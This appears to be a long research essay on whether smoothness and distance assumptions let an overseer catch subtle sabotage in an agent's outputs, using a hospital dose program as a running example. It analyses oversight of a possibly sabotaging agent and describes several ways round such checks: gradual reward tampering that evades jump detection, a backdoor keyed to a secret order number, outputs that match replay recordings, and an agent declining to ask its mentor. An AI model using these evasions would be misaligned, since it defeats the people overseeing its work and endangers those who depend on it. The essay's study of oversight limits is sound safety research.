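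1. If some action is not within the confidence radius of any active action, add it to the list.
2. Choose the active action with the highest sum of its average payoff and twice its confidence radius.

One of the two radii allows for noise in the payoffs, and the other for the possibility that a nearby action is better. The agent keeps returning to regions with high payoffs, so the radii there shrink and it has to add more actions to those regions, while the rest of the space stays thinly covered. The regret has the same form as before, except that D now depends on how many small sets are needed to cover the nearly optimal actions. If value falls in proportion to the distance from a single best action, D is 0 and regret grows as √t.

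Bubeck and colleagues assume smoothness only in a small neighbourhood of the best actions. If a cube of any dimension contains finitely many best actions, and the agent knows how steeply value falls off around them, regret grows as √t up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants, the average regret per round after a million rounds would be around 0.001 even in 100 dimensions, but the constants may grow with the dimension.

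This relaxation doesn't help with subtle sabotage, because the condition still applies near the best program, which can have near misses too. If one of them is at distance 0.001 and is worth 0, L must again be at least 1,000, whatever the values in the rest of the space.

The condition could still hold if second-rate programs had near misses and the best program, y\*, did not. But then a saboteur could return one of those near misses. An overseer could reject everything far from y\*, but this requires knowing y\*, and an overseer who already knew it wouldn't need to ask an agent for a program.

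### Smoothness for most neighbours

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is worst-case, so a few outliers can force the distances to be large everywhere. They mention an alternative that treats the value function as a random draw from a distribution under which nearby actions usually have similar values. Bandit algorithms based on Gaussian processes, a standard family of such distributions, use this assumption.

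The assumption that small changes have small effects is a sensible way to model honest mistakes. A program of 1,000 characters, with 100 possible characters in each position, has 99,000 variants that differ by one character. If ten of these contain a serious flaw that the overseer can't see, a random slip produces one of the ten about once in 10,000 times. But a saboteur who knows the program can choose one every time.

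The overseer could try to stop the saboteur from selecting the exact output by randomly changing it before using it. This works if most neighbours of a bad output are good, which isn't true of the program with ten places that can each be sound or flawed. If a saboteur returns a version with one flaw and the overseer switches one place at random, the chance of removing the flaw is 1/10 and the chance of adding a second is 9/10. Randomly changing characters in real code would also usually stop it from running.

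### A good neighbour for every bad output

Pfau and Irving's symmetric solutions assumption, that every bad output z has a good output y nearby, doesn't require value to be smooth. It requires only one good output near z, whereas the Lipschitz condition limits how much value can differ between an output and any of its neighbours. If changing a single character can ruin a program, the Lipschitz condition fails for any useful L, but the ruined program still has a good output nearby, as the symmetric solutions assumption requires.

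The assumption also holds up better against an adversary than smoothness for most neighbours does. It covers every bad output, so a saboteur can't get around it by picking an unusual one. But an overseer can infer much less from it. An overseer who has checked y can't conclude anything about the outputs around it, and one who receives z knows at most that a repair exists if z is bad, but not whether z is bad or where the repair is.

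### Detecting rewards that jump

Some safety research turns the Lipschitz condition into a test, by treating violations as a sign that something is wrong with the reward. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, consider an agent that moves between states, such as positions on a map, and receives a visible reward R(s) in each state s. In some states, which they call corrupt, R(s) differs from the true reward V(s). Earlier work had shown that this problem is unsolvable in general, so they add the following assumptions about a metric d on states:

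- At least one state is not corrupt.
- The true reward satisfies |V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′) for all states.
- Every corrupt state violates this inequality more than any clean state does, when R replaces V. The score for a corrupt state counts only its violations with clean states, while the score for a clean state counts its violations with all states.

A state's score can be the number of violations or the total amount by which they exceed the distance. The detection algorithm goes through the states from highest score to lowest. It marks a state as corrupt if the state still violates the inequality with some unmarked state, and stops at the first one that doesn't. Under the assumptions, all the corrupt states come before all the clean ones. Clean states never violate the inequality with each other, so the algorithm stops exactly when it has marked every corrupt state.

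In one of their experiments, the states are the squares of a five-by-five grid, and the true reward falls from 10 at the goal to 6 at the far edges. Two corners have a true reward of 6 but show 11. Each is next to squares showing 6 and 7, although neighbouring squares should differ by at most 1. After marking a corner as corrupt, the agent replaces its reward with the lowest value the clean squares allow. Because one neighbour shows 7, that value is 6, which in this case matches the true reward.

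An ordinary learning algorithm went straight to a corrupt corner and averaged a true reward of 48 per episode. With the detection step, the agent reached 64, the same as an agent trained on the true reward, but it needed 1.8 times as many episodes. The researchers also tried a grid where the best route had to pass through corrupt squares, which breaks another assumption behind their proof that the agent will find the best policy. The agent still reached 64 but needed 2.1 times as many episodes.

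The method can't detect corruption that varies smoothly. Suppose six squares in a row all have a true reward of 6, but their observed rewards are 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. The observed rewards of any two squares differ by the distance between them, so no pair violates the inequality. The third assumption excludes this case, so it doesn't contradict the proof. But someone who knew about the test and could tamper with the reward would raise it gradually.

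Subtle sabotage is a different problem because the jump is in the true value, V. If the overseer gives full marks to both the good dose program and the one with the extra zero, the visible reward, R, does not jump between them. The algorithm checks for jumps in R and relies on V having none, so it would miss the sabotage even with a metric on programs instead of states.

### Asking a mentor

Bandit algorithms learn which actions are bad by trying them, which is unacceptable if one bad action can do permanent harm. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". The agent has only two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which beforehand or correct a wrong guess.

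In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent ask a mentor instead. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input x, such as a patient's record, and either acts or asks what the mentor would do. The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in that round. The agent never observes these payoffs. It aims to maximise their product, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. Its regret is the mentor's probability of doing so minus its own.

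To learn anything about inputs it hasn't asked about, the agent relies on what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, they assume that

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′. In other words, treating one patient as the mentor treated a similar patient is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do for this one. The distance is between inputs. The actions form a finite set with no distance on it.

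This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks goes to zero, then in the worst case its regret goes to 1 as T grows, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the inputs into many sections in which different actions are safe. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with 10,000 sections and L = 1. In each section, one of two actions is always safe, and the other has a risk of catastrophe that rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle and averages 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds learns about at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest and is wrong about half the time, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Each one is nearly harmless, as the smoothness condition requires, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is about 0.001%.

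The main theorem adds a limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and one of the following must hold:

- The class has finite VC dimension, which means there is a largest set of inputs on which its policies can produce every possible pattern of actions. In addition, the inputs must come from distributions that don't concentrate too heavily on any small region.
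- The class has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter requirement that allows an adversary to choose each input after seeing what the agent has done.

The algorithm gives a weight to each policy in a finite approximation of the class. It queries the mentor in randomly chosen rounds and reduces the weight of policies that don't match the answers. In other rounds, it picks a policy at random according to the weights. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has already taken the same action for a sufficiently similar input, and if not, it queries the mentor. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits how bad each mistake can be.

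For inputs with n dimensions, the regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and factors that don't depend on T. So as T grows, the total risk beyond the mentor's own and the share of rounds in which the agent asks both go to zero. As with the grid, the guarantee weakens as the dimension grows. For T = 1,000,000, these rates give a regret of 0.01 and questions in 10% of rounds when n = 1, and a regret of 0.52 and questions in 72% of rounds when n = 10.

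Plaut and colleagues also show why they need something like local generalization. If every departure from the mentor's action were certain to cause a catastrophe, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and they prove that no agent can guarantee this, even with a class of finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs. If each possible program counts as an action, a safe program that becomes deadly when one character is wrong is a case of this kind.

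Their 2025 paper extends the result to settings where actions change the state the agent faces next. Plaut and colleagues assume that copying the mentor's action from a similar state leads to similar probabilities for the next state. They measure this similarity by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They prove that, under this assumption, any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much reward per round as the mentor in the long run, even when some mistakes are irreversible.

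Measuring distance between inputs rather than actions avoids comparing a good program with its near miss, but inputs can have near misses too. Two patient records may differ only by the word "not" before "allergic to penicillin", yet the right treatments are very different. Plaut and colleagues reply to such worries that the assumption only needs to hold for some numerical representation of the inputs, which the agent doesn't have to know in detail. The agent still needs to tell how far a new input is from those it has asked about, and for this they suggest existing methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. If such a detector relied on embeddings, which often place a sentence close to its negation, it might well classify the second record as familiar after the agent had asked about the first.

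The extension from two actions to many learns a separate yes-or-no rule for each action, which is infeasible if the actions are all the programs of 1,000 characters. The theorem allows an adversary to choose the inputs, but it assumes that the agent runs the algorithm as written, and an agent that wanted to do harm could choose not to ask.

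## Do bad outputs usually lie close to a good one?

Pfau and Irving's symmetric solutions assumption, that every bad output has a good one nearby, is partly a claim about the mistakes agents actually make. Software engineers have evidence on this because a common way of evaluating tests relies on a similar assumption.

### The competent programmer hypothesis

The competent programmer hypothesis is that a competent programmer who understands the task writes a program that is either correct or close to a correct one. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) states it in roughly this form. The hypothesis covers only programs written by such a programmer, whereas the symmetric solutions assumption covers every bad output and also requires a nearby good output to have a similar visible reward.

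The hypothesis lets a tester conclude that a program is correct without trying every input. Suppose a competent programmer's program P passes all its tests, while every nearby program that behaves differently from P fails at least one. If P were wrong, the hypothesis implies that some correct program Q would be nearby. Q would behave differently from P and pass every test, but we assumed that no nearby program does both, so P must be correct.

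There are usually far too many nearby programs to check. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed that tests which reveal simple errors often reveal much more complex ones too, and called this the coupling effect. If it holds, a tester needs to check only programs that differ from P by one small change.

### Mutation testing on the dose program

Mutation testing turns these two assumptions into a procedure:

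1. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a different number, a different operator or a missing statement. These copies are called mutants.
2. The tool runs the tests on every mutant. A mutant that fails a test is "killed", and the others survive.
3. The tester looks at the survivors. If one behaves differently from the original, the tests have a gap, and the tester adds a test that kills it.

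The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. For the dose program, which should refuse any dose above 40 milligrams, five mutants give these results:

| Mutant | 30 mg | 1,000 mg | 40 mg | 41 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `limit = 400` | right | right | right | wrong |
| `>` becomes `>=` | right | right | wrong | right |
| `>` becomes `<` | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| `return "refuse"` does nothing | right | wrong | right | wrong |
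| `limit = 40.5` | right | right | right | right |

If the hospital tests only 30 and 1,000 milligrams, the tests do not detect the mutant with the extra zero. Adding tests at 40 and 41 milligrams detects every mutant except the last, which gives the right answer for every whole number of milligrams.

The test at 41 also catches a program with both `limit = 400` and `>=`, although nobody wrote the test with that combination in mind. This is the coupling effect, but it doesn't always hold. For example, a program that refuses every dose above 40 except 90 passes all four tests.

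Budd and colleagues prove that coupling holds for decision tables, which list what to do under each combination of conditions. For a table with n conditions and m rules, tests that kill a particular set of at most 2nm mutants also rule out every other table that has the same conditions and actions but behaves differently. With 20 conditions and 10 rules, that takes about 400 tests instead of about a million. The proof requires each rule to have its own set of actions, and they give a counterexample for tables that don't meet this requirement. They have no such proof for ordinary programming languages.

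### Do mutants stand in for real faults?

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared 230,000 mutants with 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they took the developers' tests with and without a test that reveals the fault. They counted the fault as coupled to mutants if the extra test also killed at least one mutant that the other tests had missed.

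By this criterion, 73% of the faults were coupled. Some of the extra tests may have killed more mutants only because they ran parts of the program that no other test ran. Of the 258 extra tests that didn't reach new code, 59% still killed at least one more mutant. In a separate experiment with automatically generated test sets, those with higher mutation scores also tended to be better at finding real faults.

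The researchers examined the 95 uncoupled faults by hand and found that better rules for making mutants could have covered 32 of them. They found no suitable rule for the other 63, and 37 of those were incorrect algorithms that developers had to modify or rewrite.

Coupling depends on tests and not on distance, so the 73% figure doesn't show that 73% of the faulty programs were close to a correct one. One uncoupled fault takes only one line to correct. The condition was `u * v == 0` and should have been `(u == 0) || (v == 0)`. In 32-bit arithmetic, 65,536 times itself overflows to 0, so the faulty condition can be true when neither number is zero. A serious design flaw might also be coupled, if a test that reveals it happens to kill a mutant. The 37 faulty algorithms are the most likely to have been far from a correct program, but some of them may also have needed only small changes.

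### How large are real fixes?

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) measured the size of bug fixes directly in *Mutations*. They collected the revision histories of more than 5,000 open-source projects in four languages and trained a classifier that recognised bug fixes with about 79% accuracy. After removing differences in comments and layout, they measured each place a fix changed by averaging the number of tokens removed and the number added. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

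| | C | Java | Python | Haskell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per changed place | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Places with at most one token changed | 30% | 24% | 19% | 35% |
| Places with at most five tokens changed | 81% | 81% | 80% | 78% |
| Fixes that change only one place | 24% | 31% | 48% | 53% |

They conclude that real faults don't look like typical mutants, which usually differ from the original program by one token, and that the competent programmer hypothesis may therefore be wrong as a claim about syntax. An earlier study they cite found that only 21% of 296 errors in the typesetting program TeX were single-token faults.

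A difference of four tokens in a program of a thousand still counts as close for the symmetric solutions assumption. But most fixes in C and Java change several places, so the average understates the size of the whole repair. The averages were also higher, between 6.5 and 10.7 tokens, for fixes that the researchers had classified by hand.

A wider radius allows more bad programs to lie near the same good one, which weakens the guarantee that a random choice is good. If each position has 100 possible tokens, 99,000 programs differ from a 1,000-token program in one token, and about 8 × 10²² differ in five, although nearly all of those are gibberish.

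Gopinath and colleagues also distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, the first draft of a program of any size is close to a correct program. They consider this fairly obviously false for large programs. Mutation testing needs only the weak version, in which each fault is small. A program with 300 faults of four tokens each could satisfy the weak version while being 1,200 tokens from a correct program. The symmetric solutions assumption needs the whole output to be close to a good one, so evidence that each fault is small supports it only for outputs with few faults.

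Larger collections also contain many very small faults. Karampatsis and Sutton (2019), in *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?*, searched 1,000 popular Java projects for bug fixes that changed only single statements. About 87,000 of 884,000 bug-fixing commits (saved sets of changes) qualified, or roughly 10%. In 5,447 of the 153,652 single-statement fixes in these commits, the developer replaced a number, as one would to remove the extra zero.

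The 10% may underestimate how often faults are small, because developers often commit a small fix together with unrelated changes. *TSSB-3M* (Richter, 2022) therefore collected over three million Python fixes from commits that changed only one statement. These fixes took an average of 4.5 edits to the syntax tree. But because the collection includes only small fixes, it can't show what share of all faults are small.

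All of these studies cover code from 2022 or earlier, most of it written by people. Language models may make different mistakes. For example, they could make fewer typos but misunderstand the task more often, in which case their code might need larger repairs.

The studies also include only faults that somebody noticed and fixed. Developers may live with a bad design for years because replacing it is too much work, so it never appears as a bug fix. The studies also miss faults that nobody has noticed, which are the most relevant to subtle sabotage.

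### Changes that cause no fault

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original on every permitted input. A course handout, *Lecture 2*, gives the example of a function that finds the smaller of two numbers by returning a if `a < b` and b otherwise. Changing `<` to `<=` affects which variable is returned only when a and b are equal, so the result is always the same.

No test can kill an equivalent mutant, so when a mutant survives, the tester has to work out whether the tests have a gap or the mutant is equivalent. Budd and colleagues point out that any method that always generated a complete set of tests could also determine whether a mutant is equivalent to the original. As with canonical forms, no procedure can determine equivalence for all programs in a general-purpose language. Just and colleagues left the equivalent mutants in, which lowers the mutation scores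 but equally affects all the sets of tests they compared for a given fault.

Whether a mutant is equivalent can also depend on how people use the program. The version with `limit = 40.5` is harmless while doses are whole numbers of milligrams, but it will let through a dose of 40.3 if the hospital starts to allow fractions.

Two harmful changes can cancel out. When doses are whole numbers, changing the limit from 40 to 41 wrongly allows a dose of 41, and changing `>` to `>=` wrongly refuses a dose of 40. With both changes, the program refuses doses of 41 and above, as it should. Someone who noticed only the unusual limit and changed it back to 40 would make the program wrongly refuse a dose of 40.

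### Bad outputs without a good neighbour

A bad output can also need much more than a small correction. Suppose the hospital's real aim is to prevent overdoses over a whole day. The dose program checks each dose separately, so it allows 40 milligrams every hour. Changing the number or the comparison wouldn't fix this, because the design is wrong even if the code does exactly what its author intended. The program would need a record of each patient's earlier doses, and every program that uses it would have to supply that information.

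An output may also answer the wrong question. If doctors want to know whether a drug prevents deaths but a trial measures only blood pressure, every sentence of the trial report could be accurate without answering their question. Replacing "lowered blood pressure" with "reduced deaths" changes only a few words, but the report would then make a claim without evidence, and getting that evidence requires another trial.

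Other bad outputs lack an idea. A route planner that always takes the shortest next road can miss the shortest route. Adjusting its settings won't fix this, because it needs a different method, one that compares the total lengths of routes. But supplying a missing idea doesn't always take a long correction. A failed proof may need only one more line, though finding that line could take a mathematician anywhere from an afternoon to twenty years.

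These cases are counterexamples to the symmetric solutions assumption in *Unexploitable search* only if the overseer gives the bad output a high score and no good output with a similar score is nearby. That is quite possible. For example, an overseer who tests only single doses will give the dose program a perfect score, however dangerous it is over a day. The assumption is more plausible if the overseer already rejects wrong designs and wrong questions, so that most of the remaining bad outputs are good ones with local flaws.

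### Repair effort as a distance

The unfinished proof is only one line away from a good output by edit distance, but that line may be very hard to find. One could instead measure distance by effort. Let e(y, z) be the least work that a particular person or system needs to turn output y into output z. This work can include finding the fault, learning what the output should have been and checking the result.

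This distance depends on who does the repair. A pharmacist who knows the limit is 40 milligrams can correct `limit = 400` in seconds, but a programmer who doesn't know the drug may not notice the error.

Hu and colleagues make this dependence explicit for their automatic repair tool. They specify which programs the tool may consider, then search those for a suitable one with a low cost. For example, if the tool may only replace one number with another, it could remove the extra zero but couldn't turn a wrong `<` back into `>`. With a longer list of permitted edits, it could do both.

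Finding a small fault often takes more work than correcting it. Karampatsis and Sutton ran SpotBugs, a tool that looks for likely errors without running the program, on code with known simple faults. It produced more than 200 million warnings, but only about 12% of the faults were on a line with a warning, and even those warnings could have been about something else. Many of the faults could be fixed by changing one name or number, but a developer relying on SpotBugs would have had to read through a huge number of false alarms to find them.

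Effort is also asymmetric, because breaking something is often easier than fixing it. Suppose a program contains a random 128-bit key, written as 32 characters. Deleting the key takes a moment, but someone without a copy would need up to 2¹²⁸ guesses to restore it, even though the edit distance is 32 in both directions. With a backup, restoring the key takes about as long as deleting it, so distance measured by effort also depends on the tools and records available. Anyone can replace the right dose limit with a wrong one, but restoring the right limit requires knowing what it was.

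If the effort of doing two jobs in sequence is the sum of their separate efforts, e still obeys the triangle inequality, because going from y to w through z is one way of getting from y to w. A distance that obeys every rule for a metric except symmetry is called a quasimetric. Under a quasimetric, how near two outputs are depends on the direction of the change. The effort of ruining a good output y by turning it into a bad output z is e(y, z), and the effort of repairing z to get back to y is e(z, y).

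In Pfau and Irving's game, Bob has to offer an alternative when he flags Alice's output. If he tries to do this by repairing her program, the relevant quantity is e(z, y), the difficulty of the repair. A program that is easy to break may still be too hard for him to repair.

### Faults that an adversary chooses

Accidental faults are weak evidence about sabotage, because a saboteur can choose the rare kinds that are far from any correct program. In the study by Just and colleagues, there was no suitable rule for making mutants for about 17% of the faults. A saboteur who wanted to avoid tests based on mutants could start with faults like those.

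Budd and colleagues ran a worst-case experiment, which they called "beat the system". An expert who knew all 25 errors in 11 programs tried to hide them by choosing tests that killed every mutant but that the faulty program still passed. Only five errors could be hidden this way, three of the ten that consisted of missing code and two of the other 15. So mutation testing did fairly well even against someone who wanted it to fail. But a saboteur who writes the program also chooses the errors, and this expert chose only the tests.

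*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, 2005) reports that mutants were similar to real faults, but that faults people planted by hand seemed harder to detect. However, Gopinath and colleagues point out that only one of the programs had real faults. The researchers who planted faults in the other programs also kept only 130 of them and discarded 168 for being too easy or too hard to detect, so the comparison partly reflects this selection. They planted the faults for research on testing, not to harm anyone.

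Work can look good to an overseer without being a few edits from something good. The dose program that ignores earlier doses can look professional, and a saboteur who expects reviewers to search for small anomalies might prefer that kind of flaw. One could still argue that sabotage is more likely than accidents to be close to good work, because a saboteur has to satisfy the overseer. The person behind the Linux backdoor attempt, for example, relied on one missing equals sign, which looks like a common slip.

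More direct evidence would come from asking skilled programmers or models to write harmful programs that a given overseer accepts, then measuring the smallest repair each program needs. The results would cover only the programs those participants found, and a more capable saboteur might find others.

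## Can distance be measured by consequences instead of wording?

The size of a repair doesn't show how much damage the unrepaired program would do. Estimating that requires comparing what the two programs do with the same inputs, rather than comparing their text. One simple measure is the number of doses on which two versions of the dose program differ, but it gives a dose that nobody prescribes the same weight as one that doctors order every day. The probability that the two versions differ on a randomly chosen order would be more useful to a hospital.

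### The probability of disagreement

Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a probability of this kind for programs that control robots. A language model keeps revising a program after failed attempts at a task, and each revision could break something that used to work. Let η(P, P′) be the probability that programs P and P′ interact differently with the robot and its surroundings when both start from the same random situation. If J(P) is the probability that P completes the task, then

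|J(P′) − J(P)| ≤ η(P, P′).

To see why, suppose the two programs behave identically in 970 of 1,000 random situations. Identical behaviour leads to the same result, so they succeed or fail together in those 970. Even if P fails in all of the other 30 and P′ succeeds in all of them, the success rate changes by only three percentage points. The proof is the same argument with probabilities instead of counts. It also shows that the probability that P succeeds and P′ fails is at most η.

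The argument assumes that nothing outside the recorded interactions affects the result, and that everything is deterministic once the starting situation and the random numbers are fixed.

The bound is a Lipschitz condition with L = 1, and η is a pseudometric. The triangle inequality holds because if P and P″ behave differently in some situation, at least one of them must differ from P′ there. Unlike edit distance, η doesn't require the assumption that small changes have small effects, because it measures how often the effects differ.

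One can sometimes bound η without running any code. If an edit changes only code inside a conditional branch, η is at most the probability that the program enters that branch. Shu and colleagues also apply the bound in reverse. To raise the success rate by ten percentage points, an edit must change the program's behaviour in at least 10% of situations, so a very local repair may not be enough.

### What a distance of 0.01 leaves out

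Suppose 1% of the hospital's orders are for more than 40 milligrams but no more than 400. The good dose program and the one with the extra zero disagree on exactly these orders, so η = 0.01. The share of correct answers falls from 100% to 99%, which is the largest change the bound allows.

The distance would be 0.01 even if every wrongly allowed dose killed the patient. A program that wrongly refused orders of exactly 40 milligrams would be at the same distance from the good program if these were also 1% of orders, but its mistakes would mostly lead to a phone call to the pharmacy.

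The bound is the same for both programs because J counts every failure equally. If the values of two answers to the same order can differ by at most H, the same proof gives |V(P′) − V(P)| ≤ H · η. If an unnecessary phone call lowers the value by 1 and an overdose lowers it by 1,000, then H is 1,000 and the bound is an average loss of 10 per order for both programs. The program with the extra zero does lose 10 per order on average, but the other loses only 0.01.

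An overseer could try to find the flaw by testing random orders. If the flaw affects 1% of orders, the probability that 100 tests all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A 95% chance of finding it requires 299 tests. For a small fraction η of affected orders, the number is about 3/η, so finding a flaw that affects one order in a million with the same probability requires about three million tests.

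Each test also requires someone to know the right answer. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) avoids this by comparing programs that a language model wrote for the same task. If two programs disagree on an input, at least one must be wrong. So if they disagree on 2% of inputs, one of them is wrong on at least 1%. In the experiments, disagreement exposed more than two thirds of the incorrect programs, and it ranked 16 models in nearly the same order as tests with known answers did. But if a model puts the same extra zero into every program, the programs agree on doses between 40 and 400, and the comparison misses the error.

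### When a saboteur chooses where the difference lies

Random tests are unlikely to trigger a flaw that matters only in rare cases, and a saboteur can design the flaw that way. For example, a version of the dose program could allow any dose when the order number equals one particular 64-bit value. If order numbers are random, η is at most 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, and the success rate hardly changes. But anyone who knows the value and can choose the order number can get a lethal dose through every time. Similarly, the backdoor in the Linux code took effect only when a program made a call that should have been invalid.

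SCOPE, which checks a revised program by replaying recordings of earlier successful runs, has a related limit. Under the assumptions above, a program that makes all the same requests and stops normally is certain to succeed in the recorded situation. Depending on the set of tasks, 39% to 61% of the checks ended in such a match, and replaying took 5% to 7% as long as the original runs. A mismatch shows only that the behaviour changed, and the new behaviour may be fine. Replaying recordings is a sensible way to catch accidents, but a saboteur who knew the recordings could match every one of them and misbehave elsewhere.

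### The worst case over all contexts

One could instead take the largest difference that any use of the two programs could reveal. Crubillé and Dal Lago (2015), in *Metric Reasoning About λ-Terms*, study this idea in the λ-calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. They add coin flips, so a program can behave randomly. A context C is a larger program with a gap in it, and C[M] is the result of putting program M in the gap. The context distance is

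δ(M, N) = sup over C of |Obs(C[M]) − Obs(C[N])|,

where Obs is the probability that the whole program stops or, in some versions, that it returns "true". The supremum, written sup, is the largest value that the difference reaches or approaches.

For the dose program, a context could supply a dose of 100 milligrams and return "true" if the answer is "refuse". The good program makes this context return "true" and the one with the extra zero does not, so they are at distance 1. The version with the secret order number is also at distance 1 from the good program, because some context supplies that number. The renamed program is at distance 0. However, the distance does not grade the flaws, since a program that answers "no" instead of "refuse" is also at distance 1.

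Programs that flip coins can differ by intermediate amounts in a single run, but a context that can copy them can amplify a small difference. Suppose M always returns "true" and N does so 99% of the time. A context that runs the program once finds a difference of 0.01. A context that runs 299 copies and returns "false" if any copy does will always return "true" with M, but only about 5% of the time with N. More copies bring the difference as close to 1 as we like. The number 299 is the same as before because the context is in effect testing the program.

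In a sequel with the same main title, Crubillé and Dal Lago (2017) work out when this amplification makes the distance trivial, meaning that any two programs that contexts can copy are at distance either 0 or 1. The distance then only separates equivalent programs from inequivalent ones. They give a sufficient condition. For any two different probabilities, the language must contain contexts that turn a program with the first probability and a program with the second into results whose probabilities differ by almost 1. Whether such contexts exist depends on what the language allows:

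| Can contexts copy the program? | Can programs run forever? | Can contexts run copies in parallel? | Is the distance trivial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the second case, Obs is the probability of returning "true". If one program returns "true" 50% of the time and another 51%, a context can run 100,000 copies of the program it is given and return "true" if more than 50.5% of them do. The context's probability of returning "true" then differs by more than 0.99 between the two programs. The proof replaces the sharp cut-off with a continuous function f of the share of "true" results, where f is 0 at one program's probability and 1 at the other's.

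In the third case, Obs is the probability of stopping, and copying amplifies some differences but not others. Suppose one program always stops and another stops half the time. A context that runs n copies one after another always stops if given the first program, but stops with probability 2⁻ⁿ if given the second, so the distance between them is 1. Copying doesn't help if the first program never stops instead. A context can't distinguish the two programs without running a copy, and if that copy hangs, so does the context. Crubillé and Dal Lago prove that the distance in this case is exactly ½.

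Parallel runs remove this obstacle, because the context can continue as soon as any copy stops. With n copies of the program that stops half the time, at least one stops with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. Ordinary programming languages allow copying and parallel runs, so the last case is probably the closest to real software.

Choosing another distance wouldn't help much, because context distance is the smallest pseudometric that is at least as large as the difference in Obs and that no context increases. Any other pseudometric with these properties is at least as large, so it is at least 1 wherever context distance is 1. Cryptographers avoid the problem by limiting the context's computing time and ignoring negligible differences. One could similarly limit contexts to the checks a particular overseer can carry out.

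### Making the difference a function

*Differential Logical Relations, Part I* (Dal Lago, Gavazzo and Yoshimizu, 2019) addresses this problem by allowing distances that are not numbers. It compares the sine function with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. For an input of 0.1, the results differ by less than 0.0002. The difference grows without limit as the input gets larger, so a worst-case distance would be infinite. Yet replacing one function with the other does almost no harm in a system that only supplies inputs near 0.

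Building on an idea of Westbrook and Chaudhuri's, they describe the difference by another function:

δ(x, ε) = |sin x − x| + ε.

Here x is one program's input, and the other program's input may differ from x by at most ε. The result bounds how far apart the outputs can be.

These functions can be combined. Suppose a larger program applies the function twice, starting from 0.1. After the first step, the outputs differ by δ(0.1, 0), or about 0.00017. That becomes the input error for the second step, where x is sin 0.1, or about 0.0998. The second step gives a bound of about 0.00033, which is also the true difference between sin(sin 0.1) and 0.1. A single analysis of the larger program is enough to work out the effect of replacing any function in it with another. The bound applies to this particular context, whereas context distance takes the worst case over all contexts.

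A program usually has a nonzero difference from itself. The identity function differs from itself by ε, because inputs that differ by ε produce outputs that differ by ε. If we write "allow" as 0 and "refuse" as 1, the good dose program differs from itself by 1 when x = 39 and ε = 2, since it allows 39 milligrams and refuses 41. So the self-difference measures how sensitive a program is to errors in its input. The paper's Fundamental Lemma shows that every program in its language has a self-difference, although it can be infinite for some inputs.

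This breaks the rule that every output is at distance zero from itself. Dal Lago, Hoshino and Pistone (2025) show in *On The Metric Nature of (Differential) Logical Relations* that the triangle inequality still holds and that a program is never further from itself than from another program. They drop symmetry, partly because some useful notions of difference between programs depend on which program comes first.

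With no error in the input, the difference between the good dose program and the one with the extra zero is 1 for doses from 41 to 400 milligrams and 0 for all others. If another part of the hospital's software already blocks orders above 50 milligrams, only doses from 41 to 50 are still dangerous. Knowing which doses are dangerous is much more useful than knowing that the worst-case distance is 1. But an overseer who can write down this function has already found the flaw. The functions also don't always rank programs. If one program is wrong from 41 to 50 milligrams and another from 300 to 400, neither is closer to the good program at every dose, so somebody must decide which errors matter more.

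### Rewards and what happens next

Bisimulation metrics account for how serious a difference is. They apply to a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and receives a reward at each step. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. This definition is very strict, because even the slightest difference in a probability means the states are not bisimilar.

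Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, turn it into a distance between states s and t:

d(s, t) = max over a of [ c_R · |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + c_T · K_d(s, t, a) ].

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and the weights c_R and c_T are positive numbers that add up to at most 1. K_d is the Kantorovich distance between the two sets of probabilities for the next state. If we imagine each set as a pile of earth, K_d is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other when moving a unit of earth from state u to state v takes d(u, v) units of work. The definition is circular, but the distances converge if we start with all of them at zero and apply the formula repeatedly.

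Let V\*(s) be the most reward an agent can expect from state s onwards, with each later step multiplied by a further discount factor γ. If c_T is at least γ, then

c_R · |V\*(s) − V\*(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

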